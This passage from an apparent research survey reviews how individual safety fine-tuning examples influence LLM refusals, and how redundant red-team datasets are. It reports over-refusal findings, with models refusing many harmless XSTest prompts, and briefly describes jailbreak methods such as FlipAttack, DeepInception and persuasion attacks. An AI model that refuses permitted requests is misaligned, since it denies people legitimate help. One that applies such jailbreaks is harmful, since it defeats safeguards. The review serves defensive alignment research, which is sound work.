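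Yet filtering removed refusal but not the validation of feelings, so teaching a behaviour in fine-tuning does not guarantee that filtering can remove it. The explanation is also incomplete. Mid-training used data from Tulu 3, whose published version contains many refusals, so refusal should have appeared in the coding-only model too if seeing a behaviour in mid-training were enough for later training to bring it out. The mid-training mixture may have left out the safety data, or refusals may need more repetition than other behaviours.

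Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a version of the model from before mid-training, with four times as much fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better there, particularly for validating feelings. They did this for only two behaviours, neither of which was refusal.

All these experiments used a rough stand-in for a finished model. Only 49% of its responses counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Rosser and Lee note that models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower on this test too. A drop in refusals could therefore be partly due to the model becoming less coherent, although the comparison with random removal should account for most of this effect.

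The results also concern only one stage of training. Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. This suggests that fine-tuning data is sensible to study, but the DeepMind researchers warn against assuming that the finding applies to other model families.

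### Objections from commenters

Some readers thought Rosser and Lee's post claimed too much in its title, which says that data filtering works much worse than expected. One of the researchers agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. A developer might still keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the pretraining data, even if filtering fine-tuning data doesn't remove habits of style.

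Another commenter suggested that the features of text that bring out a character are spread across the dataset in ways nobody can interpret. Earlier work on hidden preferences in training data had found that a preference could persist even after every example that seemed to express it was removed. One of the researchers thought subtle differences in meaning were a more likely explanation, and that an expert on the subject might spot them in each document. If so, better judges could make filtering work for behaviours where it now fails.

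The most specific objection concerned bold text. Rosser and Lee had deleted the bold markers from their training documents and found that the retrained model used bold just as often. A commenter attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that deleting the markers did reduce bold text if the deletion covered the right documents. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the two used different questions or prompt formats. If the starting model already used bold that often, fine-tuning had much less room to increase it, so a filter had much less of an increase to prevent. Neither the original experiment nor the replication tested refusals.

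## Whether scores repeat across seeds, test sets and models

None of the experiments on refusals removed one example and retrained the model to measure that example's effect. The effect is probably far too small to see in an ordinary safety test, so it is hard to check whether an example's score is right. It is easier to check whether scores are stable, meaning that they rank the examples in roughly the same order when the random seed, the test prompts or the model changes.

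### How much testing one example needs

Suppose 1,000 red-team examples together cut attack success by 10 percentage points, to 10%. Each example then accounts for an average of 0.01 points, or one harmful answer per 10,000 prompts. To look for an effect this small, a developer trains one model with the example and one without it, then tests each on a separate set of n prompts. At a 10% attack success rate, the outcome of a single prompt has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard error of the difference between the models is √(0.18/n). A difference of 0.01 points equals two standard errors when n is 72 million. Even with that many prompts, the developer would see a difference that large only about half the time.

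Testing both models on the same prompts helps, because their verdicts match on most prompts and cancel out. If the verdicts differ on a share q of the n prompts, the standard error of the difference between the models is about √(q/n). Removing examples in groups helps much more. The table's figures depend on q being 2% and on removing 100 examples having 100 times the effect of removing one, which would not be true of redundant examples.

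| Examples removed | Test prompts | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different for each model | 72 million |
| 1 | Same for both models | 8 million |
| 100 | Different for each model | 7,200 |
| 100 | Same for both models | 800 |

A continuous target, such as the log-probability of a refusal, also reduces the number of prompts needed, because it changes slightly on every prompt while very few verdicts change. If one example raises the log-probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, then 10,000 prompts are enough to detect the change. The developer still has to show that the log-probability predicts harmful answers.

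Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If attack success varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting an average difference of 0.01 points takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. For a group of 100 examples, about two runs with the group and two without it would be enough, given plenty of prompts. But a group test measures only the group's total effect, so it can't rank the examples within the group.

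This explains why Wang and Jia found almost no relation between leave-one-out rankings from different seeds. Gradient-based scores don't require comparing two noisy models, because the developer calculates them from a single training run. The scores can still differ between runs.

### Early doubts about influence functions

Much of the early work on this problem used small classifiers. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, the rank correlation for a small network was 0.97 when training penalised large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The scores were also less accurate for deeper networks, and their accuracy varied with the test example. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,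 even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that the apparent fragility comes partly from how researchers check the scores. Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues removed an example and continued training from the finished model. When Epifano and colleagues did this with a handwritten-digit classifier, the test loss rose sharply, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where they had calculated the scores. Bae and colleagues' results for the proximal Bregman response support this explanation.

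The reply only partly supports influence functions. Epifano and colleagues also tested three larger image networks, and the correlation was significant only for the smallest. They warn against relying on the correlation, too. Two of their networks had a correlation of 0.85, but the estimates followed the true changes closely in one and were far off in the other.

### Data order and f-INE

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images from the same class. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Across several seeds, shuffling the training data considerably changed the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK.

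They measured each method's consistency as the average *Jaccard similarity* between the sets of examples it selected, taken over all pairs of runs. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each select 100 examples out of 1,000 and have 60 in common, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Random selection would give about 0.05. All three methods had low consistency scores.

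Panda and colleagues then redefine influence as a hypothesis test. Imagine that a developer trains a model many times, leaving out one example in half of the runs, and asks an observer to work out from the test loss which runs left it out. If the observer can only guess, removing the example makes no detectable difference. Let α be the share of runs with the example that the observer wrongly flags, and β the share of runs without it that the observer misses. If the test loss has a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, the influence is

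μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. μ is the distance between the two average losses, measured in standard deviations of the variation between runs, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. An observer who wrongly flags 5% of runs and misses half of the others gives μ = 1.64.

If removing an example changes attack success by 0.01 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, the effect is 0.02 standard deviations (μ = 0.02). An observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would correctly identify 5.2% of the runs that lacked the example, compared with 5% by guessing.

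Measuring μ directly takes hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it from a single run. At each checkpoint, it calculates the average gradient similarity between the test example and a random batch that includes the training example, then does the same with a batch that leaves it out. These two sets of similarities replace the two sets of runs. The substitution is risky because differences between the checkpoints of one run may not resemble differences between seeds.

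Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on a language model by checking whether it ranked planted harmful examples highly. They added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and did the same for abortion. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds. On average, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS. LESS missed a short story with a cynical undertone about Biden's childhood because it averages gradient similarity over the checkpoints, which hid the story's strong effect at a few of them.

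f-INE's scores also varied less between seeds. Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each example's score across the three seeds by the size of its mean, and the average over the dataset was 64% lower than for LESS. However, this ratio also shrinks when scores simply move away from zero. f-INE reports the largest value of μ it finds over all the thresholds an observer could use, which tends to push scores in that direction. The Jaccard similarity between the top-ranked examples from each seed would be more convincing.

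### Noisy estimates and real differences between runs

A score that changes between runs may still be correct. If a model learns more from an example when it comes early in training, accurate scores for that example should differ between runs that order the data differently. A TracIn score describes one run, so it could be accurate and still be of little use to a developer who is about to shuffle the data and train again.

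Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the effect of a change to the dataset as the change in the whole distribution of results over training runs. An example can alter this distribution drastically without altering its mean. Panda and colleagues give a case in which removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will train only once should remove the first example, and a developer who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

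Researchers can separate variation in the estimate from variation between training runs by repeating the estimate on the same trained model. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports doing this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The researchers trained three models with identical settings but different seeds. The strength of the learned behaviour, measured on 20 test prompts, was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7, so the runs seem to have differed. A score based on the direction of the gradients had AUCs of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers generated new outputs from the second model, the score's AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than chance. With only the first set of outputs, they would have concluded that the score worked for that seed.

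Adding up scores over groups of similar examples should cancel some of this noise, though the gain may be small. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports a test on models that make predictions from tables of data. Grouping the training tasks by the process that generated them raised the stability of influence scores across seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91, and the stability of TRAK scores from 0.78 to 0.84. A developer could similarly total the scores of all refusals of one type of attack in a safety dataset.

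### Layers and curvature

Even with one trained model and one set of test prompts, the ranking depends on how the developer calculates the scores. To save compute, researchers often use gradients from only some of the model's layers, and earlier work recommended the first layer, which converts words into numbers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this by adding wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets and fine-tuning four models. The aim was again to find harmful examples. For each scoring method, they removed the lowest-ranked 30% of examples and retrained, using ten seeds. On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers worked best on most tasks. Accuracy was 10% to 15% higher with the best layers than with the worst, which was usually the final classification layer.

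The usual way to combine layers is to average their scores, which lets one extreme value decide the result. Suppose example A scores −10, 1 and 1 in three layers, and example B scores −1 in all three. A has the lower average, but two of the three layers rank B lower. Vitel and Chhabra instead let each layer vote for the examples it ranks lowest, once for every validation example. On Mistral, voting moved final-layer TracIn scores from twelfth place to joint first among all combinations of layer and method. Averaging was therefore partly responsible for the final layer's poor results. Voting improved most results for TracIn but made those for cosine similarity worse.

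There are so many combinations of layer and method that a developer could easily find one that works by luck on a particular dataset. Vitel and Chhabra's results for Llama-3.2 1B are a reason for caution, because with ordinary averaging, no combination beat removing random examples from that model's training data.

How a method treats curvature also matters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on pretraining data. GradSim ignores curvature, K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, and TrackStar estimates curvature from the correlations between compressed gradients. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained versions without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For test sentences that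 only the full model handled correctly, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences they had left out of the other version.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Results also varied widely between patterns. In the model with the most training data, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were relevant for phrases like "There are few cars", but at most 30% were for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time. Success on one behaviour, such as bad advice, is therefore weak evidence that the same score will work for refusals. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences between methods.

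### Changing the test prompts

Habibi and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here on refusal examples. Their symbolic scores depend on which test prompts they use to fit their regression model of refusal. They scored the same 200 training pairs twice, once with 5,326 harmful prompts and once with a smaller set of 3,986, of which the model had refused exactly half. The two rankings correlated at 0.862 and shared 40 of their top 50 pairs. But the two sets share many prompts, so rankings from entirely separate sets would probably agree less. Rankings from a third set, half of it harmless prompts, correlated with the other two at 0.63 to 0.72.

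Results were much less stable across random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. The gap between the average scores of refusal pairs and harmless pairs ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so which kind of pair scored higher on average depended on the sample. Any two samples shared only two to four of their five features with the largest regression coefficients.

The language model and the training pairs were the same each time, so all of this instability comes from the estimate. The instability is also a problem for anyone planning to use a benchmark as small as HarmBench as the target.

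The scores in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, which measure damage, depended much less on the test questions. The researchers calculated the scores using 22, 36 or all 44 of their questions and trained a model on each tenth of the ranking. The relation between rank and misalignment was very similar in all three cases. Scores based only on safety questions also predicted misaligned answers to questions about the model's opinions. One likely reason is that each tenth contained 590 examples, so errors in individual scores mostly averaged out. Habibi and colleagues' method has to place single pairs correctly, which is harder.

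### Using one model's scores on another

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also compares scores across models, using the cosine similarity of gradients. Two seeds of the same model gave rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the career and education advice.

Noise between seeds can't explain a gap this large. If two models responded to the data in the same way, their scores should agree about as well as scores from two seeds of one model. Either the examples affect the models differently, or the method makes different errors on each model.

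Retraining supports the first explanation. The researchers removed the most influential fifth of the examples in one run and the least influential fifth in another, then measured the gap in misalignment between the resulting models. For OLMo 3 7B, its own scores gave a wider gap than scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model's own scores also generally gave the widest gap, which suggests that OLMo's result isn't just due to OLMo producing better scores.

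Scores borrowed from a model in the same family were not reliably better, and the best borrowed scores sometimes came from a model of a different family and size. Scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model transferred best to the 7-billion version, but they produced only about half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did. A developer who scores a dataset once and reuses the ranking for each new model can therefore expect the ranking to become less useful, even if the training method stays the same.

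Scores can agree across seeds without being accurate. Ranking examples by length would give a perfect correlation between seeds, yet length barely predicted misalignment in these experiments. The correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 are encouraging mainly because retraining separately showed that the scores predict damage.

Researchers have not run the same combination of tests on refusals. The cross-model experiments all used bad advice and covered eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Habibi and colleagues tested the stability of refusal scores on one model with 3 billion parameters, varying the test prompts but not the training seed.

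## How much safety data is redundant

When Luo and colleagues deleted 1,600 influential examples from Tulu 3, the model's refusals barely changed, probably because thousands of other refusals remained. A developer could save time and money by leaving such examples out, but it matters why they seem unnecessary.

Some redundant examples are near-copies, whose prompts differ from another example's by a few words and whose responses are much the same. A program that compares texts can find most of these without training a model.

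Other prompts look nothing alike but train the same refusal. A request for a forged passport and a request for a fake doctor's note might both train the model not to help with forged documents. The developer has to retrain the model without one of them to confirm this.

Training examples can also look redundant because the safety measure is saturated. If a model already answers 99% of the test prompts safely, more examples can raise its score by at most one percentage point, however much they would help against harder attacks. They may no longer look redundant on a harder test.

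### Repeated prompts and templated refusals

People who work with red-team data say it contains a lot of repetition. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that BeaverTails, a collection of about 334,000 safety-labeled question–answer pairs, covers more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences reword the same action. Another said that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially.

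Copying between datasets adds to the redundancy. Two interviewees had built new attack datasets from AdvBench prompts. When the researchers searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, many of the lower-ranked datasets duplicated higher-ranked ones. A developer who merges several public datasets may therefore collect the same prompts more than once. However, these are personal accounts, and the study did not count duplicate prompts.

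Safety responses are repetitive too. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared about 100,000 safety responses from each of three datasets with 100,000 responses to general instructions. They divided the number of different two-word sequences by the total number, so a lower ratio means more repetition. The ratio was 4.8% for WildJailbreak, 10.3% for the safety part of Tulu 3 and 15.2% for WildGuardMix, compared with 20.5% for the general responses.

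Within short stretches of text, however, WildJailbreak had the most varied wording of the three safety datasets. Its repetition must therefore come mostly from phrases that recur across responses, as they would if the responses followed a template. Li and colleagues note that its responses often begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". Differences in response length may explain part of the gap between datasets, because longer texts reuse more word pairs.

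Liu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to these templates. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. The model refused 63% of harmless XSTest prompts with no safety data, 74% with 10% safety data, 84% with 40% and 97% with only safety data. But they changed the amount of safety data and not the variety of its responses, so the experiment can't show that templates are responsible. The 63% rate is also surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned without safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* compared different responses, so it is better evidence that the wording matters.

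If they are right, a repeated refusal example may add no protection against attacks while still making the model refuse more harmless requests.

### The first few hundred examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2024) reported the influential early finding that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning data made Llama models much safer, but that larger amounts made them refuse more harmless prompts. Li and colleagues, summarising this work, put those larger amounts at more than 2,000 examples.

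Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 pairs from the same safety dataset, which has 2,483 pairs. Attack success on SALAD-Bench, a large public safety test, was about 58% without safety data. It fell to 38.7% with 100 randomly chosen safety examples, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000.

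Between 100 and 250 examples, each additional example lowered attack success by about 0.16 percentage points on average. Between 500 and 1,000, each lowered it by about 0.003 points, roughly a fiftieth as much. The later examples had less effect because the model had already learned most of what they cover, not because they were worse, since the researchers drew all the examples at random from the same pool. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose as the researchers added more safety data.

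Li and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns with TRIDENT-Edge, a set of 19,000 red-team examples that a program generated to cover many kinds of user and jailbreak. The unsafe rate fell to 1.00% with the first 1,000 examples and levelled off at 0.70%. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, so additional safety data did little harm at these dataset sizes.

The levelling-off is partly due to the test. Its 2,000 prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, and 0.70% is only 14 unsafe answers. In a separate experiment, a model fine-tuned on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge examples still gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of the jailbreak prompts in S-Eval, another public test, so there was room for improvement that the first test could hardly have shown.

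### Random subsets and full datasets

A more direct way to measure redundancy is to train one model on a full dataset and another on a random subset of it. Li and colleagues did this with WildJailbreak and both versions of TRIDENT. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base and a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The table gives the share of S-Eval jailbreak prompts that each model answered unsafely.

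| Dataset | Llama, random 2,400 | Llama, full dataset | Qwen, random 2,400 | Qwen, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 8.14% | 7.25% | 13.36% | 8.84% |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 9.96% | 8.33% | 11.60% | 11.80% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 32.11% | 23.34% | 27.56% | 24.81% |

On Llama, an eighth of TRIDENT-Edge did only 0.9 points worse than the full dataset, but a random subset of WildJailbreak did 8.8 points worse. On Qwen, the gap was 4.5 points for TRIDENT-Edge and 2.8 for WildJailbreak. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset's redundancy on one model holds for another. Li and colleagues give no error bars for different random draws, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

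WildJailbreak may have lost more because it mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble attacks. A random 2,400 of its examples therefore include fewer refusals than 2,400 from TRIDENT. Over six safety tests, Qwen's average unsafe rate was 10.2% with the random subset and 10.1% with the full dataset, so by this measure 99% of WildJailbreak looks redundant. But the additional examples did reduce over-refusal, from an average of 33.2% on five other tests with the random subset to 28.5% with the full dataset.

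The runs also differed in length because each made two passes over its data in batches of 32. The small sets gave 150 training steps, and the full WildJailbreak gave more than 16,000. Some of the larger dataset's advantage could therefore come from more training rather than more varied examples. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2,400 examples until the number of steps matched, as in the bad-advice experiments.

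### Choosing prompts for coverage

If much of a dataset is redundant, careful selection might beat random choice by avoiding prompts that repeat what the chosen set already covers. Li and colleagues do this with the features of a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1. They count a feature as safety-related if it is active in a larger share of safety prompts than of ordinary instructions. They then build the training set one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt with the highest value of

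(safety-related features not yet covered) / (number of words).

Suppose a 15-word prompt covers six new features and a 200-word role-play covers 20. Their scores, in new features per word, are 0.4 and 0.1, so the short prompt is selected first. A rewording of the short prompt would then score close to zero, because its features are no longer new.

The 17-word prompt about corporate fraud ranked eighth because it activated features for legal loopholes, financial misconduct and accountability. The 212-word prompt about violent protests ranked 18,773rd. It repeats one request three times, and the safety-related features it activated mostly concern violence.

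Li and colleagues compared this method with four others by selecting 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core and fine-tuning the Llama model on them. The table gives unsafe rates, with averages calculated from their results on six sets of test prompts.

| Selection method | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Lowest coverage | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| Typical prompts from clusters | 17.8% | 12.2% |
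| Highest coverage, ignoring length | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| Highest coverage per word | 10.0% | 8.9% |

Choosing examples by coverage per word beat choosing them at random on all six tests, but the examples with the lowest coverage did about as well as random ones. Li and colleagues treat the poor result for low coverage as evidence that coverage matters. If it mattered as much as they suggest, the low-coverage examples should have made the model less safe than random ones did. Some other property of the prompts chosen by coverage per word, such as their brevity, may explain part of their advantage. Comparing them with random prompts of the same length would help test this.

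The advantage also nearly disappeared under stronger training. The researchers used a low learning rate for the selection test, which made differences between datasets easier to see. In another experiment, they raised the rate tenfold. Fine-tuning on 2,400 coverage-selected examples from TRIDENT-Edge then gave an average unsafe rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.3% for 2,400 random examples from the same dataset. Over-refusal was higher with the selected examples (56.5% compared with 52.1%). With this much training, almost any set of refusals from TRIDENT-Edge would probably have brought the unsafe rate close to its minimum.

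The recommended dataset, *Less is Safer*, combines 1,200 selected refusal examples with 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama trained on this dataset had an average unsafe rate of 4.4% and an average over-refusal rate of 27.7%, compared with 2.0% and 49.2% when trained on the full TRIDENT-Edge dataset. The smaller dataset has a better overall score because it causes fewer needless refusals, and most of that benefit comes from the harmless prompts.

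In a preliminary experiment, adding 1,200 harmless prompts to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4% and raised the unsafe rate only from 0.85% to 1.10%. Li and colleagues also had a language model decide which features were safety-related. This hardly changed the unsafe rate on Llama but raised over-refusal from 27.7% to 39.1%, which suggests the choice of harmless prompts mattered more than the choice of refusals.

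### Choosing refusals of harmful requests

Pham and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to divide the safety data from Bianchi and colleagues into four types, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. When they tested 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests improved safety most. One of their selection methods, SSS-B, therefore keeps only these refusals and draws equally from each category of harm. The table compares attack success on SALAD-Bench for SSS-B and random selection.

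| Safety examples added | Random | SSS-B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 11.9% ± 1.5 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 7.8% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

With 150 examples, selection lowered attack success by 7 points. A developer choosing at random would need about 200 examples to get the same result. At every other size in the table, the ranges overlap.

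Part of the advantage comes from avoiding examples that don't teach refusal. In one pair in this safety dataset, the user writes "Demonstrate how to cook something" and the response offers to help. In another, the user asks about the laws on store robberies in Kentucky and the response is a lecture about obeying the law. A random sample includes some of these examples. The method is good at discarding them, but the result is only weak evidence that it can find the best refusals among many sound ones. Balancing the categories of harm without filtering for refusals gave 23.4% with 150 examples, so balancing and filtering both seem to have helped.

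### Choosing prompts the model fails on

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) selected prompts on which a model seems to recognise the harm but complies anyway. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and trained a probe to estimate, at each point in the reasoning, how likely the model is to refuse. In poorly aligned models, this estimate often stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Their method, Cliff-as-a-judge, scores each prompt by the size of the drop.

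They used it to choose 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success on WildJailbreak test prompts fell from 38% to 6%. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered it to 1%. A keyword filter that kept about 21,600 examples gave 2.4%, and a language-model judge that kept 5,600 gave 1.8%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the 700 examples gave 6%, the full set 2%, and the judge's selection 6.5%.

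Getting most of the benefit from under 2% of the data is a good result, but the researchers did not compare it against training on 700 random examples. Other experiments have shown that a few hundred random refusals can greatly improve safety, so the method's own contribution is unknown. The researchers also did not report over-refusal.

The score can also miss valuable prompts. If the estimated chance of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the prompt scores 0.7. But if the model doesn't detect the harm, the estimate might stay at 0.1 throughout, and the prompt scores zero. This could easily happen to a prompt that uses an unfamiliar attack, even though that prompt may be more useful for training than any other.

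### Choosing preference pairs by geometry

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to preference data. It represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers, which roughly indicates the direction in which training on the pair would push the model. Two pairs with nearly the same direction are largely redundant, even if their texts differ.

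The method looks for a set of pairs that are individually strong and different from one another. For two pairs with strengths q₁ and q₂, the main quantity it tries to increase is the logarithm of

q₁² q₂² (1 − k²),

where k is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated pairs to 1 for identical ones. Two pairs of strength 3 with a similarity of 0.99 give about 1.6. Replacing one with an unrelated pair of strength 2 gives 36, so the weaker pair is the better choice.

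The researchers selected pairs from five datasets totaling 259,000 pairs and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. The average attack success rate across four jailbreak tests was 25.4% before training and 2.3% after training on all the pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it was 19.1% when the pairs were chosen at random, 9.2% when they were chosen by a version of the method that ignored redundancy, and 4.4% when they were chosen by the full method. With 30,000 pairs, the rates were 18.9%, 3.9% and 3.4% respectively. Accounting for redundancy therefore made much more difference with 10,000 pairs (4.8 percentage points) than with 30,000 (0.5 points).

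Random choice did far worse here than in most of the TRIDENT comparisons. One possible reason is that five preference datasets from different sources vary more in quality, so it matters more which pairs are chosen. The gap was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where attack success on WildJailbreak was 7.0% with 30,000 random pairs and 3.5% with selected ones. The main comparison reports attack success, truthfulness and toxicity but not over-refusal, so the selected pairs may have made the model safer partly by making it refuse more often.

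### Rare attacks and average scores

Examples of one attack can be redundant with each other and still be essential to the dataset. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Its method, RASA, fine-tunes the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often. It also trains the part of the model that chooses experts to treat a jailbreak like the plain version of the same request.

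They found that 25% to 50% of the attack examples usually worked about as well as all of them, although results varied more for a persuasion-based attack. The full sets were already small for safety data. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which has about 500, and the researchers held out 100 of these for testing.

They also trained models on one attack at a time. FlipAttack scrambles the characters of a request, DeepInception hides the request in nested stories, and the persuasion attack rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. The table gives the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers that were harmless.

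| Training attack | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| FlipAttack | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| DeepInception | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer with hundreds of persuasion examples could probably discard half of them. But no number of persuasion examples is likely to replace the FlipAttack ones, at least with this training method.

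Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights carried over to other attacks much better. After training on FlipAttack alone, the smaller OLMoE model gave harmless answers to 100% of the DeepInception prompts and 98% of the persuasion prompts. It also refused 72% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 12% for the RASA version, and became much worse at school mathematics. If a model learns to refuse nearly everything, training on one attack can protect it against others, so examples of different attacks may look redundant in a study that measures only attack success.

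Random subsets are likely to miss rare attacks. Suppose only five of 19,000 examples concern a particular attack. A random subset of 2,400 has a 51% chance of containing none of them. With 50 such examples, the chance is about 0.1%.

A benchmark average might not reveal the loss. If 1% of the test prompts use the rare attack and the model goes from refusing all of them to answering all of them, the average unsafe rate rises by one percentage point. On Llama, the gap between training on 2,400 random TRIDENT-Edge examples and training on the full dataset was 0.9 points. That gap could reflect a slight weakening against many attacks or a complete failure against one, and only separate results for each attack would distinguish the two.

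### What attribution adds and misses

Unlike these selection methods, influence scores estimate how training on an example would change the model's response to a particular attack, so they could help a developer protect rare examples. Suppose one refusal has a score of 2 for a rare attack that makes up 1% of the test prompts, and zero for everything else. Its average score is 0.02, so it ranks below a refusal that scores 0.05 for every attack. The developer would have to score each attack separately to see that the first refusal matters much more for the rare one.

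Gradients could also help identify prompts that look different but train the same refusal behavior, because training on them pushes the model in nearly the same direction. Templated responses make this harder, since two examples with the same refusal wording may have similar gradients even if their prompts use different attacks, and a developer could mistake them for duplicates.

Suppose 1,000 refusals fall into 50 groups of 20, and any one refusal teaches the model as much as its whole group. Each refusal then has a leave-one-out value of zero, like the near-duplicates in the data Shapley example, so a developer who removed every low-scoring example would remove all 1,000. The developer could safely remove 950, but only by keeping one from each group.

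Random choice works surprisingly well in this case. If the developer keeps 200 refusals at random, each group has only about a 1% chance of losing all its refusals, but if the developer keeps only 50, about 18 of the 50 groups lose all of theirs. Deliberate selection therefore helps most when the developer can keep few examples or when some groups are much smaller than others.

Removing examples in stages and recalculating the scores after each stage is safer than removing them all at once. However, leave-one-out values reveal that a group of redundant examples is running out only when one is left, at which point they jump from zero to the full value of what the group teaches. Shapley values rise gradually as the group shrinks, but they take far more computation to estimate.

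Attribution also can't protect a model against an attack that is missing from the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset as small as theirs may not cover some extreme cases. A developer could keep a few examples of every known attack regardless of their scores, much as Song and colleagues keep prompts with few close neighbours.
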